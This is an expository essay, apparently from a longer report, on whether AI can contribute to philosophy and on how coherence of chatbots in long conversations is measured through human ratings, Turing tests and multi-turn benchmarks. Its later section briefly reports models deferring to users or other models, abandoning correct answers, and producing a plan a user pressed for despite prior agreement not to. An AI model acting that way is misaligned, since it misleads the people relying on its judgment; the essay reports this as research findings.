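Better reasoning could lead to more than one moral view. An ideal Kantian may reason as well as an ideal utilitarian, in which case better reasoning would never settle which of them is right. Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several different models and trusting them where they agree. But models trained on much the same text may agree because they share the same mistakes.

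The claim that recognising a good argument is easier than producing one is also less convincing for novelty than for quality. Readers can tell from the text alone that Parfit reasons well, but they have to know the earlier literature to tell whether an argument of his is new. Novelty may be harder to recognise than to produce, since a model might write a new argument in a minute that takes an expert weeks to confirm as new.

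Another proposal, which Bentham's Bulldog credits to Carl Shulman, is to train several very capable models to reason in different ways. Some might put more weight on intuitions and others on simple theories. Researchers would see which model did best on questions with checkable answers, such as in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then ask that model about philosophy. This assumes that reasoning habits that work on checkable questions also work on philosophical ones. They may not work in ethics, where a careful reasoner with the wrong starting intuitions could stay wrong.

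A more modest approach is to have a program check only the parts of an argument that it can. Strohmaier names decision theory and formal epistemology among the most promising areas for this. Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are building Pensatura, which *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes as a growing record of arguments. Each entry states the premises, the conclusion and a separate claim about how the premises support it, and later work can challenge any of these. A working prototype uses Lean to check arguments that have a formal version.

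Lean could confirm, for instance, that if nobody should pay for a service they don't use, and drivers don't use buses, then drivers shouldn't pay for buses. But the dispute is about whether people should pay for services they don't use, which Lean couldn't settle. A record like Pensatura's could still help in judging novelty, because it would show which premises and inferences had already appeared in the record.

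### Whether philosophy has answers to find

The philosopher Daniel Kaufman thinks it is a mistake to compare philosophy with mathematics. In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, he argues that philosophers have disagreed about every significant subject for millennia, that theories return after they have supposedly been refuted, and that philosophy will never produce a "pile of truths". He sees philosophy as closer to literature, an expression of a particular person's outlook and voice, so it matters where ideas come from. On this view, a machine-written argument lacks something important even if nobody has made it before.

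One commenter replied that the disagreement is partly a selection effect, because the questions still called philosophical are the ones that remain unsettled. Philosophers once debated whether matter is made of atoms and whether the universe had a beginning, but these questions moved into the sciences when people made progress on them.

Another commenter, A. B. Jimenez-Cordero, suggested that philosophers accumulate results even if they never settle on truths. For example, they know which objections each theory of mind faces and which versions of an argument fail. Much of this work consists of testing a claim against many objections, or looking for a variant of a theory that avoids a known problem. Jimenez-Cordero expects machines to become very good at this work because it is difficult mainly due to the number of combinations.

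If that is right, philosophers could recognise a model's contribution without agreeing on the answer to the larger question. A new objection to a theory of mind is useful if the theory's defenders have to change the theory to answer it. The objection would also be persuasive in a limited sense, since it would have convinced the people best able to resist it that the theory needed changing.

### Authorship as evidence

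A reader who can't check an argument may reasonably look at who wrote it. When a human expert chooses to defend a view, that is some evidence that the view is worth considering.

Treating an expert's defence of a thesis as a sign that it deserves attention makes most sense when there is more to read than anyone has time for. An expert who spends a year defending a strange thesis has probably rejected several worse ones first. A model will defend almost any thesis on request, so its defence is little evidence that the thesis is worth considering. An expert's endorsement partly makes up for this if the expert has read the model's argument closely and staked their reputation on it, as Goldstein did, but not if they approved it with little scrutiny.

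The argument depends on experts being better judges than language models of what is worth defending. A commenter on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) questions whether human experts think "differently and better" than language models. If models improve, readers might come to trust a good model's recommendation as they now trust an expert's. Authorship also matters less when readers can check the work. For example, a proof accepted by the proof checker Lean is valid whether a person or a machine wrote it.

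The same sentence can be more persuasive, and with good reason, when a person writes it than when a language model does, because the author's life is sometimes part of the evidence. Laas's *Filosoofia automatiseerimisest* uses the example of the claim that pleasure is the meaning of life. When ChatGPT writes this, the words come from patterns in its training data. Epicurus drew on his experience of living as a human being, which gives another human some hope that the advice will work.

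Knowing who wrote an answer can also bias a judge, so researchers hide the author's identity. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) reports on a study in which 16 philosophy scholars assessed anonymised responses and gave interviews over three years. As they became more familiar with generative AI, they increasingly recognised its formal competence but drew sharper boundaries around what they regarded as genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have been learning what the fluent answers lacked or raising the standard to keep machines below it, and it is hard to tell which from interviews with 16 people.

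## Coherence in conversation as people rate it

Someone arguing with a chatbot can reply to it, unlike a philosopher assessing a finished, anonymised answer. The chatbot therefore has to remember objections, stand by its concessions and avoid contradicting itself. If it forgets an objection, it may repeat an argument that the other person has already refuted. An argument that relies on two contradictory claims can't be sound, because at least one of them is false.

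A speaker who changes position can stay coherent by openly withdrawing the earlier claim, as in "I said free buses would cut traffic, but your figures have convinced me they wouldn't."

### Ways to lose the thread

Suppose Maria is discussing free buses with a chatbot. She asks how they would help villages with no bus service, and it answers, "Commuters love free buses." The reply is on topic but doesn't fit her last message.

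A reply can also fit the last message but not the rest of the conversation. Suppose Maria mentions at the start that her town already runs free buses on Sundays. Ten messages later she asks, "What should the council try first?" and the chatbot suggests, "A free Sunday service." That answer would seem reasonable to anyone who saw only her question.

Chatbots may contradict their own statements too. In this example, a chatbot tells Maria, "Higher parking charges would pay for the buses." When she says she drives to work and parks in town, it replies, "Don't worry, this wouldn't cost drivers anything."

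Recall across sessions is even harder. On Monday Maria explains that she uses a wheelchair and can't board the older buses, and the chatbot replies, "Then new buses should come before free fares." On Thursday it opens with, "You could be riding for free next month if the council scrapped fares now." This takes no account of her objection or the chatbot's concession, perhaps because Monday's conversation is no longer in its context window.

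### Ratings, comparisons and marked errors

Researchers can ask people to rate a whole conversation, rate each reply, choose the better of two conversations, or mark each reply for specific errors. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) tried all four methods on the same conversations. Students held 400 conversations with four chatbots, each about 30 messages long, and paid raters who had not taken part judged them.

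Raters scored eight qualities, including consistency and relevance, from 1 to 5. For the comparisons, they saw two conversations side by side and chose the one in which the chatbot was more consistent, for example. To mark errors, they checked each reply for faults such as self-contradiction, misremembering what the user said, needless repetition and ignoring the last message. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (2023), which reuses these conversations, gives an example in which three replies are labeled 0, 0 and 1 for self-contradiction, meaning the chatbot contradicted itself in one of them.

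Four chatbots make six pairs, and a sensitive method should detect a difference between most pairs that really differ. With equal numbers of conversations, the methods detected these statistically significant differences at the 5% level:

| Method | Time per conversation, for all qualities or errors | Pairs that differed in consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Rating the whole conversation | 2.8 minutes | 2 of 6 |
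| Comparing two conversations | 4.4 minutes | 1 of 6 |
| Rating each reply | 19.9 minutes | 2 of 6 |
| Marking self-contradictions | 15.2 minutes | 5 of 6 |

Marking where a chatbot contradicted the user was less informative. It distinguished only one pair of the four chatbots, though they may all have made that mistake about equally often.

To measure agreement, Finch and colleagues had a second person judge 100 of the conversations. Raters agreed more on most of the marked errors than on most of the ratings or comparisons. Ratings and comparisons were about equally reliable, except that people agreed more on which of two conversations was better overall than on how good a single one was. Raters practised on three conversations and passed a screening test before marking errors, which may partly explain why they agreed more on them.

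Agreement also depends on how much raters must remember. In *Learning to Memorize Entailment and Discourse Relations for Persona-Consistent Dialogues* (2023), four people judged whether 100 single replies matched a short description of the speaker. Their Fleiss's kappa, which like Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.671. Checking a reply against a few sentences is probably easier than checking it against half an hour of conversation.

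Self-contradictions, contradictions of the user and needless repetitions appeared in about 5% of the four chatbots' replies. Even an error rate this low can affect many long conversations. If a chatbot has a 5% chance of making such an error in each reply, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in 15 replies is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%.

The students who chatted with the chatbots tended to prefer conversations with relevant, consistent replies. The amount of knowledge a chatbot expressed was a poor predictor of their overall opinion. In the British persuasion experiments, by contrast, models were most persuasive when instructed to use facts. Coherence ratings from casual chat may therefore be of little use in predicting how convincing a model would be in an argument.

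### PersonaChat

Chatbots of the late 2010s tended to have no consistent personality because they learned from the conversations of many different people. Zhang, Dinan and colleagues tried to fix this in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (2018) with a collection of conversations called PersonaChat. Crowdworkers wrote 1,155 personas, each made up of at least five short sentences such as "I am a vegetarian." Other workers chatted in pairs, each playing one persona and trying to get to know their partner. They produced 10,907 conversations, in which each person typically sent six to eight messages of at most 15 words.

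Workers chatted with each model without being told it was a model, then rated its consistency from 1 to 5. The instructions gave "I have a dog" followed by "I have no pets" as an example of inconsistency. Human partners averaged 4.36, the best model 3.44, and a model trained on Twitter conversations 1.95.

The ratings hardly support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that models with a persona were more consistent. A persona raised the average rating by 0.08 points for one kind of model and 0.16 for another. Each average came from 100 conversations with a standard deviation of roughly 1.3 to 1.5, so the standard error of each difference is about 0.19, larger than either gain. The 0.92-point gap between people and the best model is far too large to be due to chance.

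The most coherent chatbot in the study also didn't write its own replies. It picked them from messages that people had written in the training conversations, somewhat as Ned Block's imaginary machine would, so it could not have produced a new sentence. Of the models trained on PersonaChat, the two that wrote their own replies scored 2.98 and 3.14.

### Meena

Google's Meena, a language model with 2.6 billion parameters, composed its own replies. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers up to two questions about each reply. The first was whether the reply made sense in context. Workers were told to answer no if it seemed confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong, so this one label covered accuracy and several kinds of coherence.

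A chatbot can do well on that question by giving generic replies. To show this, the researchers built a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Workers thought 70% of its replies made sense, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a language model of the time. *Will I Sound Like Me?* (2020) similarly notes that boring replies can easily be consistent with a persona.

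The second question was therefore whether a sensible reply was also specific to the conversation. If someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" would fit dozens of other conversations, whereas a reply about Roger Federer would not. The researchers averaged the two percentages:

SSA = (% sensible + % specific) / 2

SSA stands for sensibleness and specificity average. The program that said "I don't know" scored 35%, the average of 70% for sensibleness and 0% for specificity. DialoGPT scored 51%.

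In free conversations of 14 to 28 messages, the basic version of Meena scored 72%. A version with a better method of choosing replies and a filter against repetition scored 79%. Two older chatbots, Mitsuku and Cleverbot, scored 56%. People scored 86%, because 97% of their replies made sense but only 75% were specific. The human figure came from volunteers who knew they were talking to another person, while Meena's partners knew they were talking to a chatbot and may have said odd things to test it.

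Workers often disagreed about these labels. In tests with short, fixed conversations, they agreed 76% of the time on whether a reply made sense and 66% of the time on whether it was specific. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.42 for sense and 0.30 for specificity. The first value implies that chance alone would have produced about 59% agreement on sense, because most replies made sense. Averages over hundreds of replies varied much less than individual labels, and repeated tests of the same model in free conversation gave scores with a standard deviation of about one point.

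About a third of conversations with the basic version of Meena became repetitive towards the end. In one, the user accused Meena of lying, and it replied again and again that it would love to go to Japan. A filter removed any candidate reply that shared a long sequence of words with an earlier message, which stopped most of the repetition without improving the model's memory.

Meena's input included at most seven earlier messages, so by the end of even the shortest test conversation, it no longer included the opening. Meena still scored well, which shows that the test depended little on long-term memory. Adiwardana and colleagues acknowledge that their conversations may have been too short to test long-term memory, and that greetings and goodbyes may have counted for too much.

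### Later sessions and interesting replies

In *Beyond Goldfish Memory* (Xu, Szlam and Weston, 2021), Facebook researchers addressed the length problem by collecting Multi-Session Chat, a set of conversations in which the same two people talk on several occasions, learn about each other's interests and discuss them again later. Models trained on existing collections of short conversations did badly on these longer ones in both human and automatic evaluations.

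Models that searched the earlier sessions for relevant passages did better than the standard design, as did models that wrote summaries of what the speakers had said and consulted them later. Either method could let Maria's chatbot retrieve on Thursday the fact that she uses a wheelchair. But a summary has to include the right details. If it recorded that Maria had doubts about free buses but left out the reason, the chatbot would still repeat its mistake.

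*LaMDA* (2022), on a later family of Google conversation models, uses Meena's two questions and adds a third, whether a reply is interesting. As models improved, checking that replies were sensible and specific was no longer enough to measure their quality. Crowdworkers again answered yes or no, and the overall score was the average of the three percentages. The researchers separately measured safety and whether known sources supported a reply, the latter because a model could produce plausible but false replies.

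On questions like these, a new argument might be rated less coherent if its relevance isn't obvious. Someone who has been discussing fares may mark a reply about doctors and unfit drivers as off topic, unless the chatbot explains the connection in the same message.

### Turing tests

Recent studies often test whether people can tell a model from a human. Alan Turing's original game tests whether an interrogator is wrong as often when a machine takes the place of a man pretending to be a woman. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing's much-quoted figures of five minutes and 70% come from a separate prediction about the year 2000. It also describes an online version of the test in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a model. They identified their partner correctly in 68% of games overall and 60% of games with a model.

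In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time after five-minute conversations, a lower rate than for real people. They judged ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s, to be human 22% of the time, so even a program without much coherence can fool some people.

A harder version has the judge talk to a person and a machine at the same time and decide which is the person. If judges can't tell them apart, they pick the machine half the time. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this version with two separate groups of participants. After five minutes, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was prompted to adopt a humanlike persona. Llama 3.1 405B, with the same kind of prompt, was picked 56% of the time, not significantly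 different from chance. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026, according to Geekweek's *Era podrobionych ludzi. AI pierwszy raz w historii przeszła test Turinga*.

UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports that the models did much worse without the persona prompt. The prompt changed how the models presented themselves, without retraining them or enlarging their context windows. Jones says suitable prompts give models the tone, directness, humour and fallibility of people. A large part of the score therefore reflects style. A model that remembered every detail of a conversation might do worse, because people forget things.

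The results still imply a minimum of coherence, because a judge who notices a machine contradicting itself can take that as a sign that it isn't human. In most conversations, GPT-4.5 either avoided such mistakes or made ones that seemed human. But five minutes of typing allows only a few exchanges. Neuroscience News' *Advanced AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time* reports that models also passed in 15-minute conversations. Those are about as long as the conversations in the study of expert persuaders, but much shorter than weeks of talking to the same chatbot.

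*The Collective Turing Test* (2025) asked participants to tell real group discussions, of the kind people have on social media, from ones written by a model. The length of a discussion had no significant effect on their success (p = 0.36). But participants only read the discussions, so they couldn't test the model's memory by asking about an earlier point.

### Why the scores don't fit on one scale

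The PersonaChat and Meena results are on different scales, so comparing them as percentages may mislead. On PersonaChat's scale from 1 to 5, the best model's 3.44 is 61% of the way from bottom to top, and the human score of 4.36 is 84%. Two years later, Meena scored 79% and people scored 86%. By these figures, the gap would seem to have shrunk from 23 points to 7.

These percentages measure different things. PersonaChat's score is an average impression of whether someone stayed in character, while Meena's averages the share of replies that make sense and the share that are specific. A chatbot could match the human score of 86% on Meena's measure if 86% of its replies made sense and all of those were specific. The other 14% would not make sense, compared with 3% of people's replies.

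Even questions with the same name can differ between studies. LaMDA's crowdworkers labelled whether each reply made sense, while in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) the users marked the replies that did not. *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue* (2024) used a five-point scale to rate whether the meaning of a reply was understandable. The chatbot's promise to Maria that drivers would pay nothing could get full marks on that scale because its meaning is clear, even though it contradicts what the chatbot had said about parking charges.

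The raters also differed. PersonaChat's raters had just taken part in the conversation, whereas Finch and colleagues used outside readers. *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (2023) suggests that people find talking to a chatbot much more compelling than judging someone else's conversation with one, which could affect how carefully they judge it. Expectations have probably risen too, and someone who uses a good chatbot every day may be less forgiving of a mistake than a crowdworker was in 2018.

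Comparisons within a study avoid most of these problems, and they suggest that models have become much more coherent in short conversations. In 2018 people rated the best PersonaChat model well below human partners. In 2020 they rated Meena above older chatbots but still below people. By 2025 judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human in most five-minute conversations, which would be hard to explain if it lost track of the conversation as often as the earlier systems did. Human ratings provide much less evidence about how much models have improved in conversations that continue over days or weeks.

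Researchers could measure the improvement more directly by giving old and new conversations to the same raters. Google has published Meena's conversations, so a study could mix them with conversations of the same length from recent models and from people, hide who wrote what, and ask raters to mark every contradiction. The study would need new recordings to test longer conversations, because Meena's end after 28 messages.

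## Benchmarks of long conversations and how results have changed

Having people mark every contradiction gets expensive when a conversation runs to hundreds of messages. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, avoid this expense by ending the conversation with a request whose answer a program can check. For example, a user might mention early on that she uses a wheelchair and, forty messages later, ask which bus to take. The program then checks whether the reply names a bus she can board. Researchers can repeat such a test thousands of times, but it covers only the kinds of coherence that can be tested by a question with a known answer.

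### Why a large context window isn't enough

Luo, Liu and colleagues found in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (2026) that accuracy falls by up to 65% when a user reveals the necessary information over several messages, even though the whole conversation fits in the context window. They trained models to keep a short running summary instead of rereading everything. These models did better than ones that worked from the full history, and kept their advantage when given the full history again.

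One explanation is that models register the relevant message and then fail to act on it. Lee, Kim and Yoon (2026), in *From Awareness to Adherence*, tested this idea on models that listen to speech and reply in text. They used the model's attention weights, which show how strongly it draws on each part of its input, to pick out the earlier exchange that seemed most relevant. They then calculated the probability of each possible next token with and without that exchange, and exaggerated the difference:

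score = log P_without + α × (log P_with − log P_without)

When α is 1, the model behaves as it ordinarily would. Lee and colleagues found that 2.5 worked best. Suppose a chatbot is about to tell Maria what the council should pay for first. Without her remark about the wheelchair, "fares" has a probability of 0.6 and "ramps" 0.1. With the remark, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.3, so "fares" is still more likely. With α at 2.5, the scores correspond to 0.6 × (0.4/0.6)^2.5, or 0.22, for "fares" and 0.1 × (0.3/0.1)^2.5, or 1.56, for "ramps", making "ramps" much more likely.

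This raised one model's pass rate on questions about what the user had said earlier from 22.7% to 39.3%, with no further training or new information. The model must therefore already have had information that it could have used but didn't. It still failed most of the questions, and exaggerating the effect of the whole history instead of one exchange made another model worse.

### How small errors add up

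If each reply is consistent with everything before it with probability 0.99, and errors are independent, the chance that all 50 replies in a conversation are consistent is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. Over 76 replies it is 47%. To complete 50 replies without an error 95% of the time, a model could make only about one error per 1,000 replies.

Errors probably aren't independent. They may cluster in certain conversations, for example because the topic is confusing. If nine conversations in ten contained no errors and one reply in ten was wrong in the remaining conversations, the overall error rate would still be 1%, but about 90% of 50-reply conversations would be free of errors. The error rate may also rise as a conversation goes on, because every reply adds something that the next one could contradict. A rate of 1% measured in short conversations would then be too low for long ones.

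One error can also cause others, since a model's replies become part of the text it reads next. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took 157 conversations in which a model had failed a task it could do when given the whole instruction at once. They replaced one of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", replayed the user's later messages and let the model continue. In 48.4% of the conversations, at least one such replacement led the model to succeed.

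They tried about six replacements per conversation, so some of these successes may be due to chance. When they retested 60 of the largest effects two more times, 72% gave the same result every time. Replacing all of a model's earlier replies fixed 51% of failed conversations but made 15% of successful ones fail, so a model's earlier replies can also help it.

### Splitting one instruction across a conversation

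The best-known test of this kind comes from Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces, which they call shards. The instructions covered six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving school mathematics problems, captioning tables and summarising documents.

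In one of the mathematics problems, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes and wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long he will need, and later messages give the rate, the target and finally the melting. A model that answers before the last message will probably say three hours. The right answer is five hours, because 8 of the 20 snowballs melt each hour.

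GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. It was given the full instruction, revealed at most one piece per message and chose the piece that best fitted the conversation so far. Fifteen models each attempted every instruction ten times in each format, producing more than 200,000 simulated conversations. As a control, the models also received all the pieces at once in a bulleted list. They did about 95% as well with the list as with the original instruction, so the rewording explains little of the results that follow.

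When the pieces arrived one at a time, performance fell by 39% on average. This figure averages each model's percentage loss on each task, so a task with low scores counts as much as one with high scores. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 96.6 to 72.6 on Python and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. The scoring was generous. The 2026 conference version, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, explains that a model could answer after every message and got credit for its best attempt.

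### Lost ability or lost reliability

Laban and colleagues scored each model on ten attempts at each instruction. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of those ten scores and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. In the split format, a model's good and bad attempts at the same instruction differed by about 50 points on average.

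Most of the fall was therefore a loss of reliability, but these two percentages are not shares of the 39%. The definitions may also make ability look more robust than it is. Most of the tasks have right-or-wrong answers, which score 100 or 0. If a model went from ten successes in ten attempts to three, its 90th percentile would stay at 100, and the whole decline would count as unreliability. Aptitude in this sense is close to what a model "can" do if a person is allowed to pick the best of many attempts. Someone who has one conversation with the model should expect its average performance.

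Making the models less random hardly helped in split conversations. At the lowest randomness setting, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 points to 2.8 on whole instructions, but it stayed at around 30 in split conversations, even when the simulated user was as predictable as possible. Small differences in wording early on seem to change how the rest of the conversation goes.

Laban and colleagues identify four behaviors that contribute to the problem. Models answer too early and fill the gaps with assumptions. They also hold on to their earlier wrong answers, give too little weight to messages in the middle of the conversation, and write long replies that add further assumptions. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting an instruction into just two messages caused the problem.

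The clearest evidence that earlier replies do harm comes from an attempted fix, in which the user restated every piece in one message at the end of the conversation. This raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, but the model scored 90.9 when it received the same list with no conversation before it. The final message contained everything the model needed in both cases, so the 14-point difference must come from the earlier conversation.

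Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, think that models misunderstand what the user wants and that their abilities are intact. When a second model rewrote the user's messages as explicit instructions, performance fell much less. This fits the evidence that models guess too early, and the two explanations may describe the same failure. In an argument, working out what the other person means is part of the task anyway.

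### Whether newer models get lost less

Laban's team has since tested models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python. The Decoder describes the baseline as a single prompt containing all the pieces. If so, the comparable 2025 figure is about 36% (1 − 0.61/0.951), and the improvement is only three points.

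Li and colleagues gave old and new models the same version of the test, which makes the comparison fairer. GPT-4o lost 19.3 points when the instruction was split, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7. Luna, the newest of these models, lost about 30% less than GPT-4o, but its loss was still considerable. In the original study, GPT-4o lost about 28 points. The two studies' results for GPT-4o therefore differ by about nine points, which is more than the difference between GPT-4o and Luna, so comparing a 2025 score from one team with a 2026 score from another can easily mislead.

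*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 414 of the instructions, from four of the six tasks. Eight models averaged 91.7% on whole instructions and 55.4% on split ones. Two were small older models, but the leading models' scores also fell sharply. GPT-5.6 Luna's average over the four tasks fell from 93% to 64%, while GPT-4.1's had fallen from 94% to 63% in the 2025 study. Luna probably handles split instructions somewhat better than GPT-4.1 did, because it was scored more strictly, with only its last answer counted.

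Scores differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On split Python tasks, Luna scored 93%, compared with GPT-4.1's 72.6%. On split database queries it scored 43%, slightly below GPT-4.1, and none of the eight models did better than that. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers' work on conversational coding has improved results on the Python tasks. If they are right, training makes models coherent in the kinds of conversation it covers but may do little for other kinds.

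The size of the fall also depends partly on the baseline. *SCB* (2026), which tests models with spoken input and output, found that GPT-4o Realtime scored 76.6% on split tasks. This was 5 points lower than when it received the same pieces together, but 6.6 points higher than when it received the original instruction.

In these tests a language model plays the user and the tasks are artificial, but *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses follow-up questions from real patients. GPT-5 averaged 75.2 out of 100 on patients' opening questions and 59.0 on later ones, while GPT-4o fell from 58.2 to 50.2. GPT-5's score fell further, but its later answers still scored higher than GPT-4o's first ones. The scores may drop because later questions are harder, since a patient who writes back has often had the easy part answered.

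### Memory over dozens of turns

Most of these conversations are short. LoCoMo (2024) and LongMemEval (2025) measure how well models retain information over longer histories. LongMemEval uses separate sessions, so it resembles the case in which Maria explains on Monday that she can't board the older buses and comes back on Thursday. A chatbot can pass that kind of test by remembering her objection, even if it doesn't understand how the objection affects its case for free fares.

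MultiChallenge (2025) is closer to an ordinary conversation. It covers four recurring difficulties and is scored with a checklist written for each conversation. Lee and colleagues used a spoken version with three to eight exchanges. One part checks whether a model stays consistent with its own earlier replies, such as by recalling which items it recommended. The three speech models they tested passed 19%, 26% and 29% of these conversations. Those figures can't be compared with the public leaderboard, because the researchers replaced the official model judge, o4-mini, with GPT-5 nano. Speech models may also lag behind text models.

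*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) has the longest conversations. It is a Chinese-language benchmark of 209 tasks that run from 12 to 76 turns. The researchers studied real failures of a large chatbot and wrote new conversations that reproduce six kinds of mistake. In one conversation, the user mentions cat hair on the couch, spends dozens of turns on skincare, television and yoga, and then asks for flowers that are easy to grow. A model fails if it suggests lilies, which are toxic to cats. Other tasks involve following a long list of revised instructions, keeping linked figures up to date, picking out objects by several attributes, waiting until agreed conditions are met, and working out what "it" refers to.

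Each task has its own list of requirements, with 6,317 across all tasks. One score gives partial credit, weighted by each requirement's importance, and a strict score counts a reply only if it meets every requirement. A decisive mistake, such as the lilies, sets both scores to zero. A program checks one kind of task, and three model judges check the rest, with very high agreement (Fleiss's kappa of 0.835). They agree much more than raters of arguments do, presumably because each judgement concerns a narrow fact, such as whether a price is right.

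GPT-5.5 scored highest of 22 configurations, with 77.2% partial credit and a strict score of 41.1%. Grok 4.5 scored 75.8% and 39.9%, close enough that the difference could be chance. The researchers kept 209 of 1,340 candidate tasks, partly for their difficulty, so the strict score doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 fails in most long conversations.

The two scores together are another sign that errors cluster. Tasks have about 30 requirements on average. If GPT-5.5 met each one independently with probability 0.77, it would meet all 30 less than once in 2,000 attempts, yet it met every requirement in 41.1% of its replies. The gap is partly due to the rule that a decisive mistake cancels everything else, and to some tasks having only a few requirements. But replies also seem to tend to be either entirely right or wrong in several places.

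The table gives the main scores. Ye and colleagues also report the figures for Multi-IF, an earlier test of whether models keep following instructions over three turns.

| Test | Date | Conversation | Result | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-IF | 2024 | 3 turns | Best model falls from 87.7% to 70.7% | Eight languages |
| Laban and colleagues | May 2025 | One piece per message | 15 models lose 39% on average | Best attempt counts |
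| Laban's later test, reported by The Decoder | GPT-5 onward | One piece per message | Loss of 33% | Baseline may be the bulleted list |
| Li and colleagues | September 2026 | One piece per message | GPT-4o loses 19.3 points, GPT-5.6 Luna 13.7 | Last answer counts |
| Chen and colleagues | September 2026 | One piece per message | Eight models fall from 91.7% to 55.4% | Four tasks, last answer counts |
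| MultiChallenge, spoken version | 2026 | 3 to 8 exchanges | Three models pass 19% to 29% on self-consistency | New judge, speech input |
| Hy-MultiTurn | 2026 | 12 to 76 turns | GPT-5.5 meets every requirement in 41.1% of replies | New test, in Chinese |

Scores on Hy-MultiTurn vary a lot with the kind of mistake being tested. Some tasks test whether a model keeps linked figures consistent. For example, a user might set a monthly price of 99 and an annual price of twelve months less 20%, then change the monthly price several times. If the monthly price ends at 149, the annual price must go from 950.40 to 1,430.40. The best models can now do this. Grok 4.5 scored 90.0% on these tasks, although the weakest model scored 19.6%. On remembering a detail mentioned casually early in the conversation, the best score was 71.2%.

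Ye and colleagues traced some errors with linked figures to the models' own earlier replies. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an old price after the user had changed it, because its earlier replies still contained the old one. Removing the models' replies from the history reduced such errors but made models more likely to forget casual details. Letting models reason before answering raised scores by 7 to 14 points. In Laban and colleagues' study, the performance of the two reasoning models had dropped as much as that of the others, so reasoning may help more when the model already has all the information than when the information is still arriving.

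### Holding a position and giving one up

In an argument, a coherent speaker keeps a justified position when the other person merely repeats an objection or gets annoyed, but changes position when the objection is good. A test has to include both situations, because otherwise a model could get full marks by never changing its mind or by always giving in.

A simple measure is the percentage of good objections that change a model's position, minus the percentage of bad ones that do. A model that changes its position after 90% of good objections and 80% of bad ones scores 10 points. One that does so after 60% of good objections and 5% of bad ones scores 55, though it is more stubborn. None of the benchmarks in the table measures this, but they contain some related evidence.

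Hy-MultiTurn's tasks about holding back come closest to testing resistance to pressure. In one, the user and the chatbot agree on the formal conditions for quarantining a batch of medicine. The user later asks for a quarantine plan and presses for it with a screenshot and an unsigned draft, but none of this meets the conditions. The chatbot should list what is known and what is missing, without writing the plan. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on these tasks, 64.8%, and the weakest model scored only 15 points lower. Extra reasoning helped least on these tasks, so models seem inclined to produce what the user asks for even when they have agreed not to.

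Chen and colleagues tested whether models keep track when a user changes their mind. In their example, a user is buying four bags, suggests buying two instead, and then either accepts or rejects the change. Accuracy on split instructions was 55.4% without any suggestion, 49.9% when the user accepted it and 47.4% when the user rejected it. Two neutral clarifying messages in the same place lowered accuracy to 51.0%, so much of the loss comes from the extra messages alone. But when the models made new mistakes, they often included the rejected or outdated requirement, so they may have treated it as current because it had been mentioned.

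*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 did worse the more often users changed their minds. Training can help. When Chen and colleagues trained four models to answer as they would have if they had seen only the final requirements, accuracy rose by 10.8 points on average.

This weakness would matter in a debate about buses, because people often raise an idea to dismiss it. If Maria says, "We could charge only tourists, but that would be impossible to enforce," a chatbot with this weakness might later argue as though she had proposed charging only tourists.

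Instructions are easier for a chatbot to handle than arguments, because the user decides what they want and the chatbot only has to notice that decision. In an argument, it must also judge whether the objection is sound. Language models that judged debates and discussed them in groups had to do this, and some gave up right answers when they were outnumbered. The persuasion experiments provide little evidence about this ability, because researchers told the models which side to argue.

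Models therefore seem to have two opposite faults. They keep their earlier answers when new information should change them, and they defer to users or other models when they shouldn't. The evidence for each fault comes from different tasks and models, so it doesn't show whether any single model has both.

### What a long argument would demand

The longest of these conversations has 76 turns, while those in the British persuasion experiments averaged seven. A model that can track prices correctly for dozens of turns is unlikely to become incoherent in a nine-minute chat, so incoherence probably didn't limit persuasion much in those experiments. Coherence would matter more in an argument that continued for weeks.

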